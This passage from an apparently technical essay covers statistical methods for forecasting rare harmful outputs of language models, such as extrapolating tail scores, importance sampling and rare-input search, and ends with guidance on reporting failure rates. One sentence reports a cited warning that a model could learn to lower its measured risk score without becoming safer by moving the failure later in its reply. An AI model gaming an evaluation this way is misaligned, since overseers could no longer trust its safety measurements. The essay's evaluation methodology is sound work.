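The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close. Overall, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to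 all the scores.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is often tiny. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term, the average error was only a factor of 1.5.

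The method requires test and deployment prompts to come from the same population, and the test to include the kinds of prompt that prove riskiest in deployment. It also requires the line to stay straight far beyond the observed scores. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same generated requests, so they did not test what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour. Their largest deployments were small enough to check directly, whereas a forecast for billions of prompts would extend the line much further.

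Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tried the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, although the test and deployment prompts came from the same collection.

A rare kind of prompt can cause such underestimates. If it makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the population, the chance that it is absent from $m$ test prompts but present among $n$ deployment prompts is

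$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right].$$

If a kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 prompts will miss it and a deployment of 100,000 will include it. The fitted line then describes only the common prompts, however well it fits them. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that when the tail is straight, fitting the top ten scores tends to overestimate the risk. This may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only 34% of the time. An evaluator can't rely on this cautious bias, because a missing kind of prompt can easily outweigh it.

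Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by moving the failure later in its reply.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar extrapolation to 7,725 queries, consisting of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. It uses 30% for evaluation and 70% as the simulated deployment. This is an easy test of extrapolation because the deployment set is only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and it is even easier if paraphrases of the same query are in both sets.

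Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by making failures more common during the test and then reweighting them, as with oversampled risky prompts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) does this for the replies to a single prompt by sampling from a distribution in which failures are more likely. If this distribution almost never produces one type of failure that accounts for half the true total, the estimate will usually be about half the true value. Searching for rare inputs has a similar weakness. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, the search often finds no input that triggers them, and the estimated probability falls to zero.

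### What a report should state

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on one another. Developers can easily provide some of this information. For example, Anthropic says that it tested Claude Sonnet 5.5's honesty in about 4,100 simulated sessions, which another model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. If one kind had never appeared, a reader could calculate an upper bound of about 0.07% on its rate, assuming independent sessions and a reliable reviewer.

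A report on rare failures should state:

- Population: where the prompts or tasks came from, and during what period.
- Selection rule: how the evaluator chose them, and whether anyone had used them to train or adjust the model.
- Unit: whether one trial is a prompt, a reply, a conversation or a whole attack campaign.
- Number of trials, $n$, in that unit.
- Number of failures, in the same unit, with the rule for grading them.
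- Dependence: the size of any families, the number of replies per prompt, and the correlation the evaluator estimated or assumed.
- Interval: its confidence level, whether it is one-sided, and how the evaluator calculated it.
- Claim supported: the failure rate that the test rules out, and for which population.

A short report might read: "We drew 52 requests at random from a list of harmful requests written by our own experts, and wrote ten versions of each. We had not used any of them in training. The model gave one reply to each of the 520 prompts, and our grader judged none of them harmful. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.57% if the prompts are independent and 0.82% if prompts from the same request have a correlation of 0.1. These results support a failure rate below 1% on requests like those on our list, as judged by our grader. We have not estimated the failure rate in ordinary use."
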